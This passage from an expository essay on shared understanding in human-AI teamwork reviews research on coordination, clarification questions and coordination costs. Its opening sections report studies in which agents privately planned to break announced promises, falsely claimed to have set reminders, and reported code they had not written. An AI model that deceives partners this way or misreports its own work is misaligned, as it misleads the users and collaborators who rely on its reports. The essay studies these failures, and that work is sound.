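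The agents in CooperBench had nothing to gain from breaking their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) placed models in games where they could gain by announcing one action and taking another, and found that leading models readily did so. *When Agents Lie* (2026) examined whether agents planned this deception. In repeated games, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its intention to the others and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken promises had already been planned in private. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was at least 96% in two of the games.

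These percentages also describe only the promises that agents broke. The games rewarded deception, so they reveal little about how the same models would behave in a shared programming task. They do suggest that an agent can fail its partner in two ways. A CooperBench agent that loses track of what it promised might do better with a written record and a check before it reports completion. Better memory would not help an agent that announces one thing while planning another.

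None of these experiments included people. Khatua and colleagues believe that agents need the same coordination abilities to work with humans, but their results do not show this. A person might catch a missing piece of code that an agent would overlook, or might trust a confident report more readily. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, so the success rates may understate what current models can do.

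### Promises to people

An agent can also fail its user by making a promise it cannot keep. A chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run again until the user next writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment because nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry it out. The user reasonably stops worrying about the task, just as Bob stops studying the map once Alice agrees to lead.

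Tang and colleagues tested this on four openly available models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). They used 293 scripted requests for reminders, later deliveries, calls from staff and similar services. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their responses failed. In 37.2% of responses, the agent made a promise it could not keep, and in another 8.7% it falsely claimed to have already done something, such as set a reminder.

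GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading commercial model, failed in only 4.4% of responses under the same conditions. In 81.6%, it declined the request or told the user how to get the result another way. Across all conditions, it gave 5,860 responses and never falsely claimed to have completed an action.

The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own. People who checked a sample found that the automatic system flagged failures too readily. If every such disagreement counts in the small models' favour, their failure rate is still at least 31.5%. The choice of requests also mattered. The researchers wrote about half from templates, and the small models failed in 26.2% of responses to requests drawn from real voice-assistant commands.

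Giving agents a scheduler helped, but they still didn't keep some promises. Even with the scheduler, the small models failed in 14.8% of responses, and they never called it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. GPT-6.1 Sol never called it for 1.2% of such promises, too few cases to give a precise rate.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the small models:

- A plain description of what the agent could and could not do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when it had no tools. It made no difference when the agent had a scheduler.
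- An instruction to use the right tool or decline removed more failures, but with a scheduler available, the rate at which models refused requests they could have met rose by 8.8 percentage points.
- A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite faulty ones cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, with fewer needless refusals.

Rewriting a reply makes it honest but does not set the reminder. It still helps the user a great deal, because someone who knows that an agent can't help will make other arrangements. The Basic Compact similarly allows a partner to withdraw as long as the other is told.

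A partner also has to know who can release it from a promise. If Alice has agreed to lead Bob home, Bob can release her from that promise, but another guest at the party can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in group chats. Smaller models kept honouring a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all of the models took up a released promise again when a bystander told them to. Telling the models who had the right to release a promise corrected their tendency to defer to the wrong person.

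The 2004 judgement still holds if entering "fully" into the Compact means doing what a competent human partner does. Models can now make agreements in ordinary language, and GPT-6.1 Sol usually declined duties it could not perform. But agents have also ignored what their partners told them, reported work they had not done, and let the wrong person cancel a promise. None of these experiments followed a person and an agent through a long job like Stappers's search with Claude, where both have to maintain the agreement.

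Which duties an agent can take on also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, as well as on the model. For example, a model can send a promised reminder only if its operator has given it a scheduler. Tests of an agent therefore have to use the same setup it will have in use.

### What people's ratings can show

Another way to study an agent as a partner is to ask the people who have worked with it. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for this purpose in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. In both, people rate statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

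The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative a partner seemed during one task. Its 14 statements draw on a list of eight qualities of a good agent by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson. Bradshaw and Feltovich also worked on the "Ten Challenges" paper. People rate whether they felt the agent kept them informed about its actions, and whether they felt they could predict its reactions and influence how it proceeded.

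The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt part of a team. Three of its nine statements, such as "The agent and I were a team", concern the team as a whole. Three concern the person's own contribution, and three concern the partner's. Both scales have versions for human partners, so researchers can compare human and machine partners.

Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with 409 participants in total. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on limited hints from each other. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program that followed rules derived from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The researchers expected the learned program to be the hardest to understand.

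| Partner in Hanabi | Perceived cooperativity | Team | Own contribution | Partner's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Learned program | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The students rated the learned program far below the other two partners. After the games but before giving their ratings, they found out whether each partner was human, which may have affected the small difference between the person and the rule-based program. It can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs.

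The students knew the rule-based program was not human when they rated it highly, which counts against the strongest version of Groom and Nass's prediction. Their overall sense of teaming was not significantly lower with this program than with a person, but that score includes ratings of their own contribution, which hardly varied between partners. A few rounds of a card game also require much less trust than a job on which someone's safety or livelihood depends.

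In the second study, 182 people recruited online used four versions of a chatbot to check facts in encyclopedia articles. The versions differed in how well they supported the task and whether they took extra actions on their own, such as simplifying the text. The third study asked 133 electric-car drivers about Tesla's trip planner. Attig and colleagues left out the teaming scale because the planner shows little agency, but the cooperativity scale remained consistent. This supports the argument that teamwork requirements can guide the design of systems that people wouldn't consider teammates.

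The cooperativity scale was highly consistent in all three studies. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's items agree, averaged 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. The three items about the person's own contribution averaged only 0.55. People tended to rate themselves highly whatever their partner was like, perhaps because they saw themselves as cooperative, or because players cannot stop cooperating in Hanabi.

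Attig and colleagues have not yet compared either scale with task performance, errors or other objective signs of cooperation. Cooperativity ratings correlated strongly with how competent people thought their partner was (0.74 on average), so a good score may partly reflect a favourable general impression of the partner.

Ratings can be especially misleading when an agent makes promises about the future. If a chatbot falsely says it has set a reminder, the user may rate it as dependable, then miss the appointment the next day. Someone would have to check the agent's actions to discover the failure.

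Low ratings can reveal problems that a record of the agent's actions would not show. An agent may publish its status every second, but if users say they did not know what it was trying to do, its status display has not worked for them. High ratings on the same item are weaker evidence, because people can feel they understand an agent and still be wrong. Researchers could test people's understanding by pausing the task, asking them what the agent will do next and comparing their answers with what it does.

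## How shared understanding is built, lost and repaired

A person can feel sure of understanding a partner and be wrong, even when the partner is human. Klein and colleagues trace many coordination failures to such mistakes. They describe common ground as a process in which the parties keep testing, updating and repairing their beliefs about what each other knows. Common ground needs this upkeep because it wears away as the situation changes and each party sees different parts of it.

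An exchange in an operating theatre shows how much partners can leave unsaid while common ground holds. A supervising anaesthetist had left a patient with a senior resident while he checked on another case. The patient's heart rate fell, and the resident treated it and paged his supervisor, but the treatment pushed the rate too high. The supervisor came in, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating fast. "Yeah, well, better than nice and bradycardic," the resident replied. From this the supervisor understood that the heart had earlier been too slow, which was worse in this operation, and the two could start looking for the cause.

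### Three parts and a shared basis

Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts.

- Initial common ground is what the parties bring with them, such as general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and what they know of each other's training and habits. Both anaesthetists knew the terms and knew which heart rate was worse.
- Public events so far are what has happened in the activity up to now. They include the precedents that the parties have set and the options they have lost, since a surgeon can't put back tissue that she has cut out. The supervisor had missed the fall in heart rate, and the resident's reply filled the gap.
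- The current state of the activity is what the parties can see of the work as it stands, such as the readings on a monitor or the pieces on a chessboard.

Anyone who joins late does not know the public events so far, and neither does a language-model agent that starts a new session. When Stappers restarted Claude after a crash, Claude had to get the history from the file of notes.

The parties mainly need to know each other's roles, skills, goals and routines, and what Klein and colleagues call stance, which covers tiredness, time pressure and competing priorities. They don't need identical knowledge. How carefully they must check each other's understanding depends on the activity. A nod is enough for friends chatting, while people negotiating a contract will test each other's understanding of a clause.

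Levesque and colleagues' definition of joint commitment relies on mutual belief, an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Clark argues in *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, that nobody could hold such a series in their head. Two people need two beliefs at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. With three people, the third level has 27.

Clark prefers a finite definition that he takes from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition p is common ground for a group if some basis b meets three conditions:

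1. Everyone in the group has information that b holds.
2. b indicates to everyone that they all have this information.
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

His example is a conch shell that he and his son examine on a beach. The basis is the scene, including the shell and the two of them looking at it. It is excellent evidence that there is a shell between them but poor evidence of the shell's age. Alice and Bob's direct agreement to drive in convoy is also such a basis, because both took part and each saw the other do so. A message relayed by another guest is a weaker basis.

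People still act on their own beliefs about what they share, and those beliefs can differ. In Clark's hypothetical example, he thinks the shell is a snail's, his son thinks it is a conch, and each assumes the other agrees. Neither would notice the difference until Clark asked about the snail shell and his son said, "What snail shell?"

Clark holds that anything that helps people coordinate must rest on a shared basis. Klein and colleagues describe four of these coordination devices in an email exchange between two co-authors who need to talk about their paper. The two settle on two o'clock by agreement. Each answers promptly by convention. One will ring the other's office by precedent, since they have always talked there before. Neither mentions the paper in the emails, because it is the salient subject between them at the time.

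### Maintaining common ground

Klein and colleagues list six activities by which teams maintain common ground. In Alice and Bob's convoy, they might look like this:

| Activity | In the convoy |
|---|---|
| Preparing: settling what everyone needs to know and which routines to use | They agree on a route and on where to wait if they lose each other. |
| Sustaining: adding clarifications and reminders | At a red light, Alice calls out that they turn left after the bridge. |
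| Updating: telling others what changed while they could not see it | Alice hears on the radio that a road has closed, and tells Bob. |
| Monitoring: watching partners for signs of trouble | Alice checks her mirror. |
| Detecting anomalies that suggest a loss of common ground | Bob does not indicate when she does. |
| Repairing the loss | She pulls over and asks him where he thinks they are going. |

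The Basic Compact obliges the parties to repair misunderstandings, but they can do so only if they have learned from the other five activities that something is wrong.

Much of this work falls at the boundaries between joint actions, which Clark also calls phases. Large activities contain phases within phases. For example, writing a paper includes making an outline, which includes collecting the main sources. Leaving a phase is hard because each party needs evidence that the action succeeded. Someone who presses a lift button wants to see the light come on, and a speaker looks for nods or a paraphrase before moving to the next point. If one party thinks a phase is over, it may have to point out to the other what marks the end.

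An agent can falsely signal that a phase of joint work has ended successfully. One CooperBench agent did this when it told its partner it had added a check that the merged code did not contain.

### The joint action ladder

Clark breaks the response to any signal into four steps, which he calls the joint action ladder. Klein and colleagues apply them to the emails between the two co-authors, whom they call F and K. After F writes, K has to do four things:

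1. K must attend to the message. A virus may have disabled his email, in which case he never learns that it arrived.
2. He must perceive its contents. With hundreds of new messages, he may open F's and not read the detail.
3. He must understand what F wants.
4. He must act on it, by replying or doing what F asked.

Each step depends on those below it, so evidence that a higher step was completed is usually evidence that the lower ones were too. Clark calls this downward evidence. K's answer that he is free all tomorrow afternoon shows F that he noticed the email and read it, and suggests that he understood it, so F does not need to ask about each step.

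Inferring a later step from an earlier one is risky because a person can stop at any step. K may not have read the email F sent, and may reply "Got it" without understanding it. People make these inferences all the time, and Klein and colleagues accept that they must, since nobody could confirm every message at every step and still get any work done. People can watch for signs that an inference was wrong, but when such signs appear, they usually wonder whether the other person is stupid or crazy.

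### The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown

Klein and colleagues found one kind of mistaken upward inference so often in the incidents they studied that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It has four steps:

1. Party A believes that party B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore does not ask.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows.

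When A wrongly assumes that B knows something, the problem is worse than a simple gap in knowledge, because A interprets whatever B says and does as if B knew, and so sees evidence that there is no gap. A explains away anything odd, and their views drift further apart until something happens that A can't explain.

Their main example concerns a talk on decision making that Gary had given in Scotland. He could not accept an invitation to repeat it in Vienna, so his colleague Dave agreed to go. Dave had no time to prepare a talk, but Gary assured him that he would only have to give the same presentation, and had his production associate, Veronica, send it to him. The day before the trip, Gary dropped in and found Dave under pressure because he still had material to put together. Gary was puzzled and asked whether Dave had received the presentation. Dave had, but said it had big gaps. When they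 went through the slides one by one, Gary finally asked where the exercise was, and Dave said he had never heard of it.

The handouts for the exercise were in a separate text file. Gary used "the presentation" to mean everything he had used in Scotland, but Veronica thought it meant the file of slides. She didn't know that anything was missing, so she had no reason to ask, and Gary assumed she had understood. Dave then confirmed that the file had arrived, which strengthened Gary's mistaken belief even though it showed only that Dave had received something.

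Veronica might have prevented the problem by replying that she had sent the file named "Scotland", which could have reminded Gary of the other one. Klein and colleagues doubt that such reports generally help much. She would probably have described the file only if she had been unsure what to send, and in that case she would have asked. They think Gary would have done better to explain that he wanted Dave to run the same session in Vienna. Veronica could then have worked out that he needed the exercise.

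Asking a direct question doesn't always repair shared understanding. In a flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a leak in one wing's fuel tank, but the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make the wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. Watching the recording afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling badly but he had managed to keep it level. He had assumed that the others already knew about the leak, so he thought the captain was asking how he was coping.

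Shared understanding can be lost when the person who knows the reason for a plan is no longer involved, as happened on a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead, agreed a new route with the captain and the air traffic controllers, and turned to his 30 or so other flights. The next control centre put the aircraft back on the old route. The captain agreed, assuming that the centre knew about the storms, but its controllers lacked complete weather data for that area and had other traffic to handle. The old route left the aircraft trapped south of the storms, where it circled until fuel ran low. The crew then flew through the weather to land in Miami.

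These cases illustrate the pattern well, but they can't show how common it is, because Klein and colleagues don't report how many incidents fit it and how many don't. They also name other reasons teams lose common ground, such as inexperience working together, a sudden loss of communications, or a leader who gives orders without a clear rationale.

### Can anyone observe common ground?

The four steps of the breakdown refer to what each party believes, which an observer can't see. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, raised a related objection to Clark's theory. They tried to use his model of conversation to analyse a video of surgeons performing part of an abdominal operation with an endoscopic camera. They found the model hard to apply and concluded that common ground was "a confusing metaphor rather than a useful explanatory mechanism". They advised researchers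 to describe joint activity without it.

They reached this view after trying to work with Clark's ideas. In *Dissecting Common Ground* (2001), Koschmann, LeBaron, Charles Goodwin, Paul Feltovich and colleagues had studied how people in endoscopic surgery point things out and correct misunderstandings about them. They found an earlier model by Clark and Catherine Marshall useful as a vocabulary but were unsure how to interpret parts of it. Feltovich later joined Klein in writing the account of joint activity, which cites the 2001 paper as a warning that people may believe they are seeing the same thing when they are not.

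In *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg defend Clark's theory within computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how groups work together through computers. Two of Koschmann and LeBaron's objections are that Clark neglected the physical and social surroundings people use to make decisions, and that common ground is "a place without place", which they could not find in the talk they studied. Nova and colleagues reply that these objections treat common ground as purely mental. They argue that coordination devices also contribute to it, and that anyone can observe some of these, such as spoken agreements and features of the scene.

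They support this with a field game in which ten groups of three students searched their campus for a virtual object. The players carried tablets with a map where they could write notes to each other and look up their partners' locations. Afterwards, the researchers replayed each game to its players and asked how they had known what the others were doing. Players most often mentioned the plan they had made in the three minutes before the start, followed by messages during the game. They also mentioned seeing on the map where their partners were heading.

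This answers the complaint about surroundings better than the one about observation. The researchers could see the plan and the map, but they still had to ask the players whether they had relied on either, and people who explain their actions during a replay may make them sound more deliberate than they were. Koschmann was not persuaded, and argued in *The Trouble with Common Ground* (2016) that Clark's shared-basis model still does not adequately explain how meaning develops from one turn to the next.

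Designers can use the idea without settling this dispute, because they can control what each party sees, what it has to confirm and what is recorded. It is harder for an investigator to show that a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown caused an accident. In the fuel-leak simulation, nobody could have known what "No" meant if the first officer had not been there to explain it.

### How often language models ask

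The breakdown begins when one party doesn't know it should ask, so how readily a language model asks matters. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for moves that build or repair common ground in three collections of English conversations. Two, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people talking to OpenAI's models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers on a sample.

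| Move | With a model as assistant | With a person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% of user turns | 3% |
| User clarifies | 6% of user turns | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% of assistant turns | 2% |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45% of assistant turns | 5% |

Human assistants clarified no more often than models did. Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that people clarified three times as often as models, but that figure compares users with assistants. More tellingly, users had to correct models six times as often as they corrected a person, which suggests that the models needed to ask more than they did. However, the collections contain different tasks, so some of the gap may come from what people were trying to do.

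The gap is larger for follow-up questions, which build on what has already been said. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was human. The models often used acknowledgements such as "I understand", yet their users then had to correct them more often. These phrases encourage a mistaken upward inference on the ladder, because a model can produce them even when it has misinterpreted the request.

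Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of first turns showed a user dealing with a misunderstanding, and after any turn that did, the next had a 30% chance of doing so too. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may confuse what follows, but some requests are also harder to get right, and the figures can't separate these two explanations.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Some are clear, and others need a clarification or a follow-up question. The models they tried, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the expected kind of response to 23% of requests on average, while random choice would score 33%. The models scored 96% on requests that needed no question, but when a question was needed, they asked it only about 2% of the time. A small Llama model's score rose to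 54% when a separate program predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted the model to ask about them.

The test depends on that program's predictions, which were only modestly better than chance. It counts an immediate answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, though many users would rather have the answer than a question. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may not describe current models.

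People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which a human builder followed a partner's instructions. When it was unclear what an instruction referred to, the builder almost never asked and instead acted on an assumption. Some of these ambiguities caused confusion later. Language models given the same dialogues sometimes asked a precise question immediately. Acting on an assumption is often sensible if the builder can see the result and easily undo it.

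The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well partners understand each other. Partners should also need fewer questions as they build common ground, and *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) is designed to detect this change. Pairs work on a series of puzzles, with or without a shared view of the pieces. The benchmark records whether the finished puzzle matches the target and how the mix of clarifications, repairs and acceptances changes from one trial to the next.

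### What questions do for the result

Asking the user questions can help an agent considerably when a request leaves out something essential. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested programming agents on underspecified versions of standard coding tasks. In the best case, agents that could question the user performed 74% better than agents that could not. The same agents had difficulty telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, so an agent that uses answers well may still fail to notice that it needs them.

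This difficulty makes the ladder less reliable with machines. A person who acts on a message has usually read and understood it, but a language model can write a plausible response to a request that nobody could understand as it stands. A fluent answer to the RIFTS request "I need to remove a heart" would be weak evidence of understanding, because it is unclear whether the request concerns surgery, a drawing or a message.

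*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests understanding separately from action, so that what an agent appears to have understood can be compared with what it built. It gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, 100 incomplete requests for new software. After each agent has questioned the client, the test scores its answers to questions about the requirements and whether its program passes all the acceptance tests. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the nine models, acts as both client and judge. The simulated client is always available to answer, so the results may not carry over to a busy person who answers late or has not yet decided what they want.

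Questions can also affect the person who answers them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that a question, an answer and an acknowledgement give both sides evidence that they have reached common ground. After this exchange, the user may check the result less carefully, even if it still contains errors. This reasoning applies the ladder to the user's side, since a good question shows that the agent has identified an ambiguity but not that it will handle the answer correctly. Asking also takes the user's time and attention, which has to be weighed against the consequences of a wrong assumption.

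### When written context goes stale

Agents that work over days or weeks often rely on stored documents, such as goals, specifications and notes on earlier decisions, for what a human partner would remember. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, argue that access to the same documents is not enough, because the documents stay the same while the work changes. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how far collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on.

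Their paper is conceptual and draws on small studies of two teams and on the researchers' own experience at Microsoft. The researchers used AI tools to help analyse the interviews and have not yet tested the framework on new cases. The cases can show how shared understanding fails, but not how often it does.

Four members of a scientific team took part in the first study. The team kept its notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could read. It also used what it called question loops, in which an agent asked one question at a time before any analysis began. The members often answered together, and once a question drew different answers from three people, exposing a disagreement they had not known about. But much of the discussion that settled such points never reached the agent or the repository. When one member passed on an agent's code or analysis,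 the next could often see what it did but not why, and had too little information to continue the work.

The second study drew on interviews with seven people in a machine-learning research team, who stayed aligned mainly through regular meetings. Between meetings, members could all believe they were pursuing the same objective while having slightly different ideas of what should take priority or what would count as success. Agents made these differences harder to notice by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

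Lindley and colleagues also saw the problem in their own shared repository. Their agents consulted the written goals and specifications first, but the team had often changed its thinking in later meetings. The repository also held transcripts of those meetings, 186 by the time of writing, and there were so many that it was hard to know what an agent was working from. Adding documents may therefore do little good by itself. Lindley and colleagues cite Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

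An outdated goal file can cause the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown even when no one is careless. The team discussed a change of plan in a meeting, so they believe the agent knows about it. The agent has only the old file, which looks complete, so it doesn't ask. It starts work promptly, and the team takes this as a sign that it has what it needs. A competent-looking result can hide the mistake even longer.

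Lindley and colleagues describe collaboration as a cycle in which people and agents build a shared understanding, act on it, gradually lose it and rebuild it. They suggest marking the status of a document as well as its contents, for example whether a goal is current or historical, and whether the team has kept or replaced a plan. These labels can also go out of date, and team members may disagree about them, so someone has to maintain them. Recording every discussion would bury the important points, so they advise keeping the reasons a later reader would need to judge a decision.

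They also propose that systems should prompt people to check their understanding at what they call consequential moments, when the next action depends on a document of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Handing work over is one example. On the flight to Miami, the second control centre received a new route but wasn't told about the thunderstorms that explained it. A prompt to ask why the route had changed would have been far less trouble than the detour.

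## What coordination costs and who pays

Stopping to check a partner's understanding takes time that both partners could have spent on the work. Klein and colleagues call such burdens coordination costs and identify four kinds, drawing on earlier research.

- Synchronisation overhead is the time one party loses while waiting for another to finish. A user pays it when she can't continue until an agent's run has ended.
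- Communication overhead is the effort of managing a handover, such as writing the notes that let Claude pick up its search after a crash.
- Redirection overhead is the effort that goes in the old direction after someone has announced a new one. If a manager changes a specification at noon and an agent receives the new version at two, its work in between is wasted.
- Diagnosis overhead is the extra work of finding the cause of a problem when several parties could have produced it.

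The time and effort that coordination takes limit how finely a team can usefully divide its work. Four runners typically share a 400-metre relay, so each runs 100 metres and the team makes three handovers. With 24 runners, each would run less than 17 metres and stay fresh, but the team would lose time at each of 23 handovers. If it finished slowly, the coach would also have 23 handovers to examine. Similarly, in large conversations each person waits longer for a turn, sometimes so long that they forget what they wanted to say.

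Teams can reduce some of the effort of coordinating during a task by preparing beforehand. Relay runners rehearse the baton exchange, so a runner only has to call "stick" for the next one to reach back. Klein and colleagues observe that effective teams build as much common ground as they can before a critical period, so that messages can be short when time is scarce. Sumner's three hours of conversation with Claude before the Bun rewrite were this kind of preparation.

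### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that two people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own, from the start of each contribution until both accept it. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort.

Speakers often don't produce sentences their listeners will understand at once, although an older principle held that they should. In one experiment, a person had to identify an abstract figure for a partner and described it, in a questioning tone, as "the person ice skating that has two arms?" He could not know whether his partner would recognise the figure from this rough description, but offering it and letting the partner respond took less joint effort than searching for a perfect one, which he might never have found.

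At other times, one person takes on extra work to reduce the pair's total effort. Speakers usually correct their own mistakes, because a correction by the listener takes extra turns and the speaker still has to accept it. People also dictate addresses in short pieces and wait for the listener to repeat each one. In one recorded exchange, the listener repeated "Forty-one" and the speaker immediately corrected it to forty-nine. The pauses slowed them both down, but a letter sent to the wrong house would have caused them more trouble.

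Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of reaching shared understanding and identify who pays each.

| Cost | What takes the effort | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning what to say | Speaker |
| Production | Speaking, typing or writing it | Speaker |
| Reception | Listening or reading, and waiting for the message | Addressee |
| Understanding | Working out what it means, especially without context | Addressee |
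| Start-up | Getting the other's attention and opening the exchange | Both |
| Delay | Pausing to plan or revise while the other waits | Both |
| Asynchrony | Managing without precisely timed replies | Both |
| Speaker change | Passing the turn from one to the other | Both |
| Display | Pointing at things or showing them | Both |
| Fault | Living with the effects of a mistake | Both |
| Repair | Putting the mistake right | Both |

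People trade these costs against each other, and the best trade depends on the medium. In face-to-face talk, a long pause can suggest that the speaker has dropped out, so people speak quickly and settle for imperfect sentences. Readers of a letter don't notice where the writer paused, but correcting a misunderstanding by post is slow, so letter writers put more work into their wording.

The right amount of effort also depends on how much understanding the task requires, and the parties may disagree about that. A father teaching his five-year-old son to use a machine may keep testing him long after the boy thinks he understands.

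Clark and Brennan were describing people, who have to put effort into talking and writing. A language model can produce a thousand words in seconds, but its user still has to read and understand them. Long messages therefore take the sender almost no effort, which removes the usual reason for brevity. An agent will keep the combined effort of sender and reader low only if its designers give it some way to account for the reader's effort.

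### When a message is worth sending

In STEAM, Tambe's rules for teams of software agents, an agent compares the cost of speaking with the cost of silence before deciding whether to send a message. STEAM is based on the theory of joint commitment, which requires partners to reach mutual belief but does not specify when they should send messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) reports that agents in an earlier system by Nick Jennings announced that they had achieved the joint goal as soon as they believed it.

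Suppose a helicopter agent learns something that should end the team's current activity. The team gains a benefit B by ending the activity. Sending a message costs Cc. If the agent stays silent, there is a probability τ that its teammates do not know the fact, and they then end the activity out of step with one another, at a penalty of Cmt. The expected values for the team are:

- Send the message: B − Cc
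- Stay silent: B − τ × Cmt

The agent should therefore send the message only if τ × Cmt > Cc.

In clear weather, the pilots do not announce when they reach a point on their route, because their teammates can probably see this and little harm follows if they can't. The pilots do report an enemy tank, even though their teammates have probably seen it too, because the consequences would be severe if they had not. In poor visibility, the pilots also announce points on the route, because their teammates are less likely to know where they are.

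STEAM uses a similar rule for starting an activity. An agent asks for confirmation if γ × Cme > Cc, where γ is the probability that the team is not yet committed and Cme is the penalty for starting without that commitment.

An agent may also be unsure whether what it has seen matters. A distant tank may pose no threat, and a false alarm would make the team abandon a good plan. Tambe adds δ, the probability that the event really does end the activity, and Cn, the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The agent now sends the message only if:

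δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

If δ is low and the nuisance cost of a false alarm is high, the agent can send a weaker message that warns of a possible threat without telling the team to change its plan. The warning helps less than a correct instruction to stop, but Tambe assigns it no nuisance cost.

STEAM's agents used only low, medium and high values in these formulas, and programmers supplied the costs. To estimate τ, an agent assumed that teammates in the same place could see whatever it could see. That assumption can lead to a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. If the agent wrongly assumes that its partner has seen the tank, it will set τ too low and stay silent when the partner most needs the message.

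### Too many messages and too few

Tambe compared three versions of a four-helicopter team, all using the same cost estimates. The balanced team followed the rule, the cautious team always communicated, and the reckless team sent a message only when the penalty for silence was high. He ran them under six conditions that varied in visibility, message cost and who could hear which radio channel.

The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six agents, its message traffic kept the simulation from running in real time on the single workstation Tambe allowed each team.

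Under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because an agent withheld a message. Its teammates probably needed the message, but omitting it carried only a medium penalty. When Tambe let every agent hear the orders meant for the commander, the team reached the battle position but got stuck there for lack of other messages.

In a second simulation, with transport helicopters, a reckless team completed the mission with only one or two messages. Tambe accepts that the balanced team could have sent fewer in that case. When he then made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the balanced team still coped, but the reckless team did not. So few messages had been enough before only because nothing unexpected had happened.

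Klein and colleagues expect the same of human teams, arguing that sending fewer signals to save effort makes a breakdown more likely, and the team must then spend effort on diagnosis and redirection. Clark and Brennan add that misunderstandings tend to snowball, because failing to understand one remark makes the next harder to follow. As a team communicates less, its total coordination cost should therefore fall at first and then rise. Tambe's simulations fit this pattern, but a few scripted missions can't establish how much communication would minimise that cost for a team that includes people.

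Communication can also cause a breakdown when it is badly timed, even if it takes little effort. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers asked pilots for information in the middle of a checklist, and the pilots then missed critical steps.

### Acting, asking or waiting

An agent that works for one person can often also act without consulting them. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proposed a rule for choosing whether to do so. His prototype, LookOut, was an email assistant that decided when to help its user schedule a meeting, according to Mutlu's lecture slides. Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut as able to recognise users' intentions, decide when to start a dialogue and find the best time to intervene.

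Horvitz's rule starts with p, the probability that the user has a particular goal, given what the system has observed. It assigns a utility, u, to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants:

- Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- Expected utility of waiting = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

Asking the user is a third option, with its own pair of utilities. The system chooses the option with the highest expected utility. It usually waits when p is low, acts when p is high, and asks in between if asking is not too disruptive.

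The numbers in this example are invented. A programming agent is tidying up a project when it finds a folder of old test results. It estimates a 90% chance that the user wants the folder deleted. The example measures the burden on the user in minutes of their time.

- If the agent deletes the folder and the user wanted to keep it, she needs 60 minutes to recreate the results. The expected cost of deleting is 10% of 60, or 6 minutes.
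- If the agent asks, she needs 4 minutes to read the question, answer it and return to what she was doing.
- If the agent leaves the folder and she wanted it gone, she later spends 10 minutes checking and deleting it herself. The expected cost of leaving it is 90% of 10, or 9 minutes.

Asking is cheapest here, but the answer changes with the cost of an error and the cost of an interruption.

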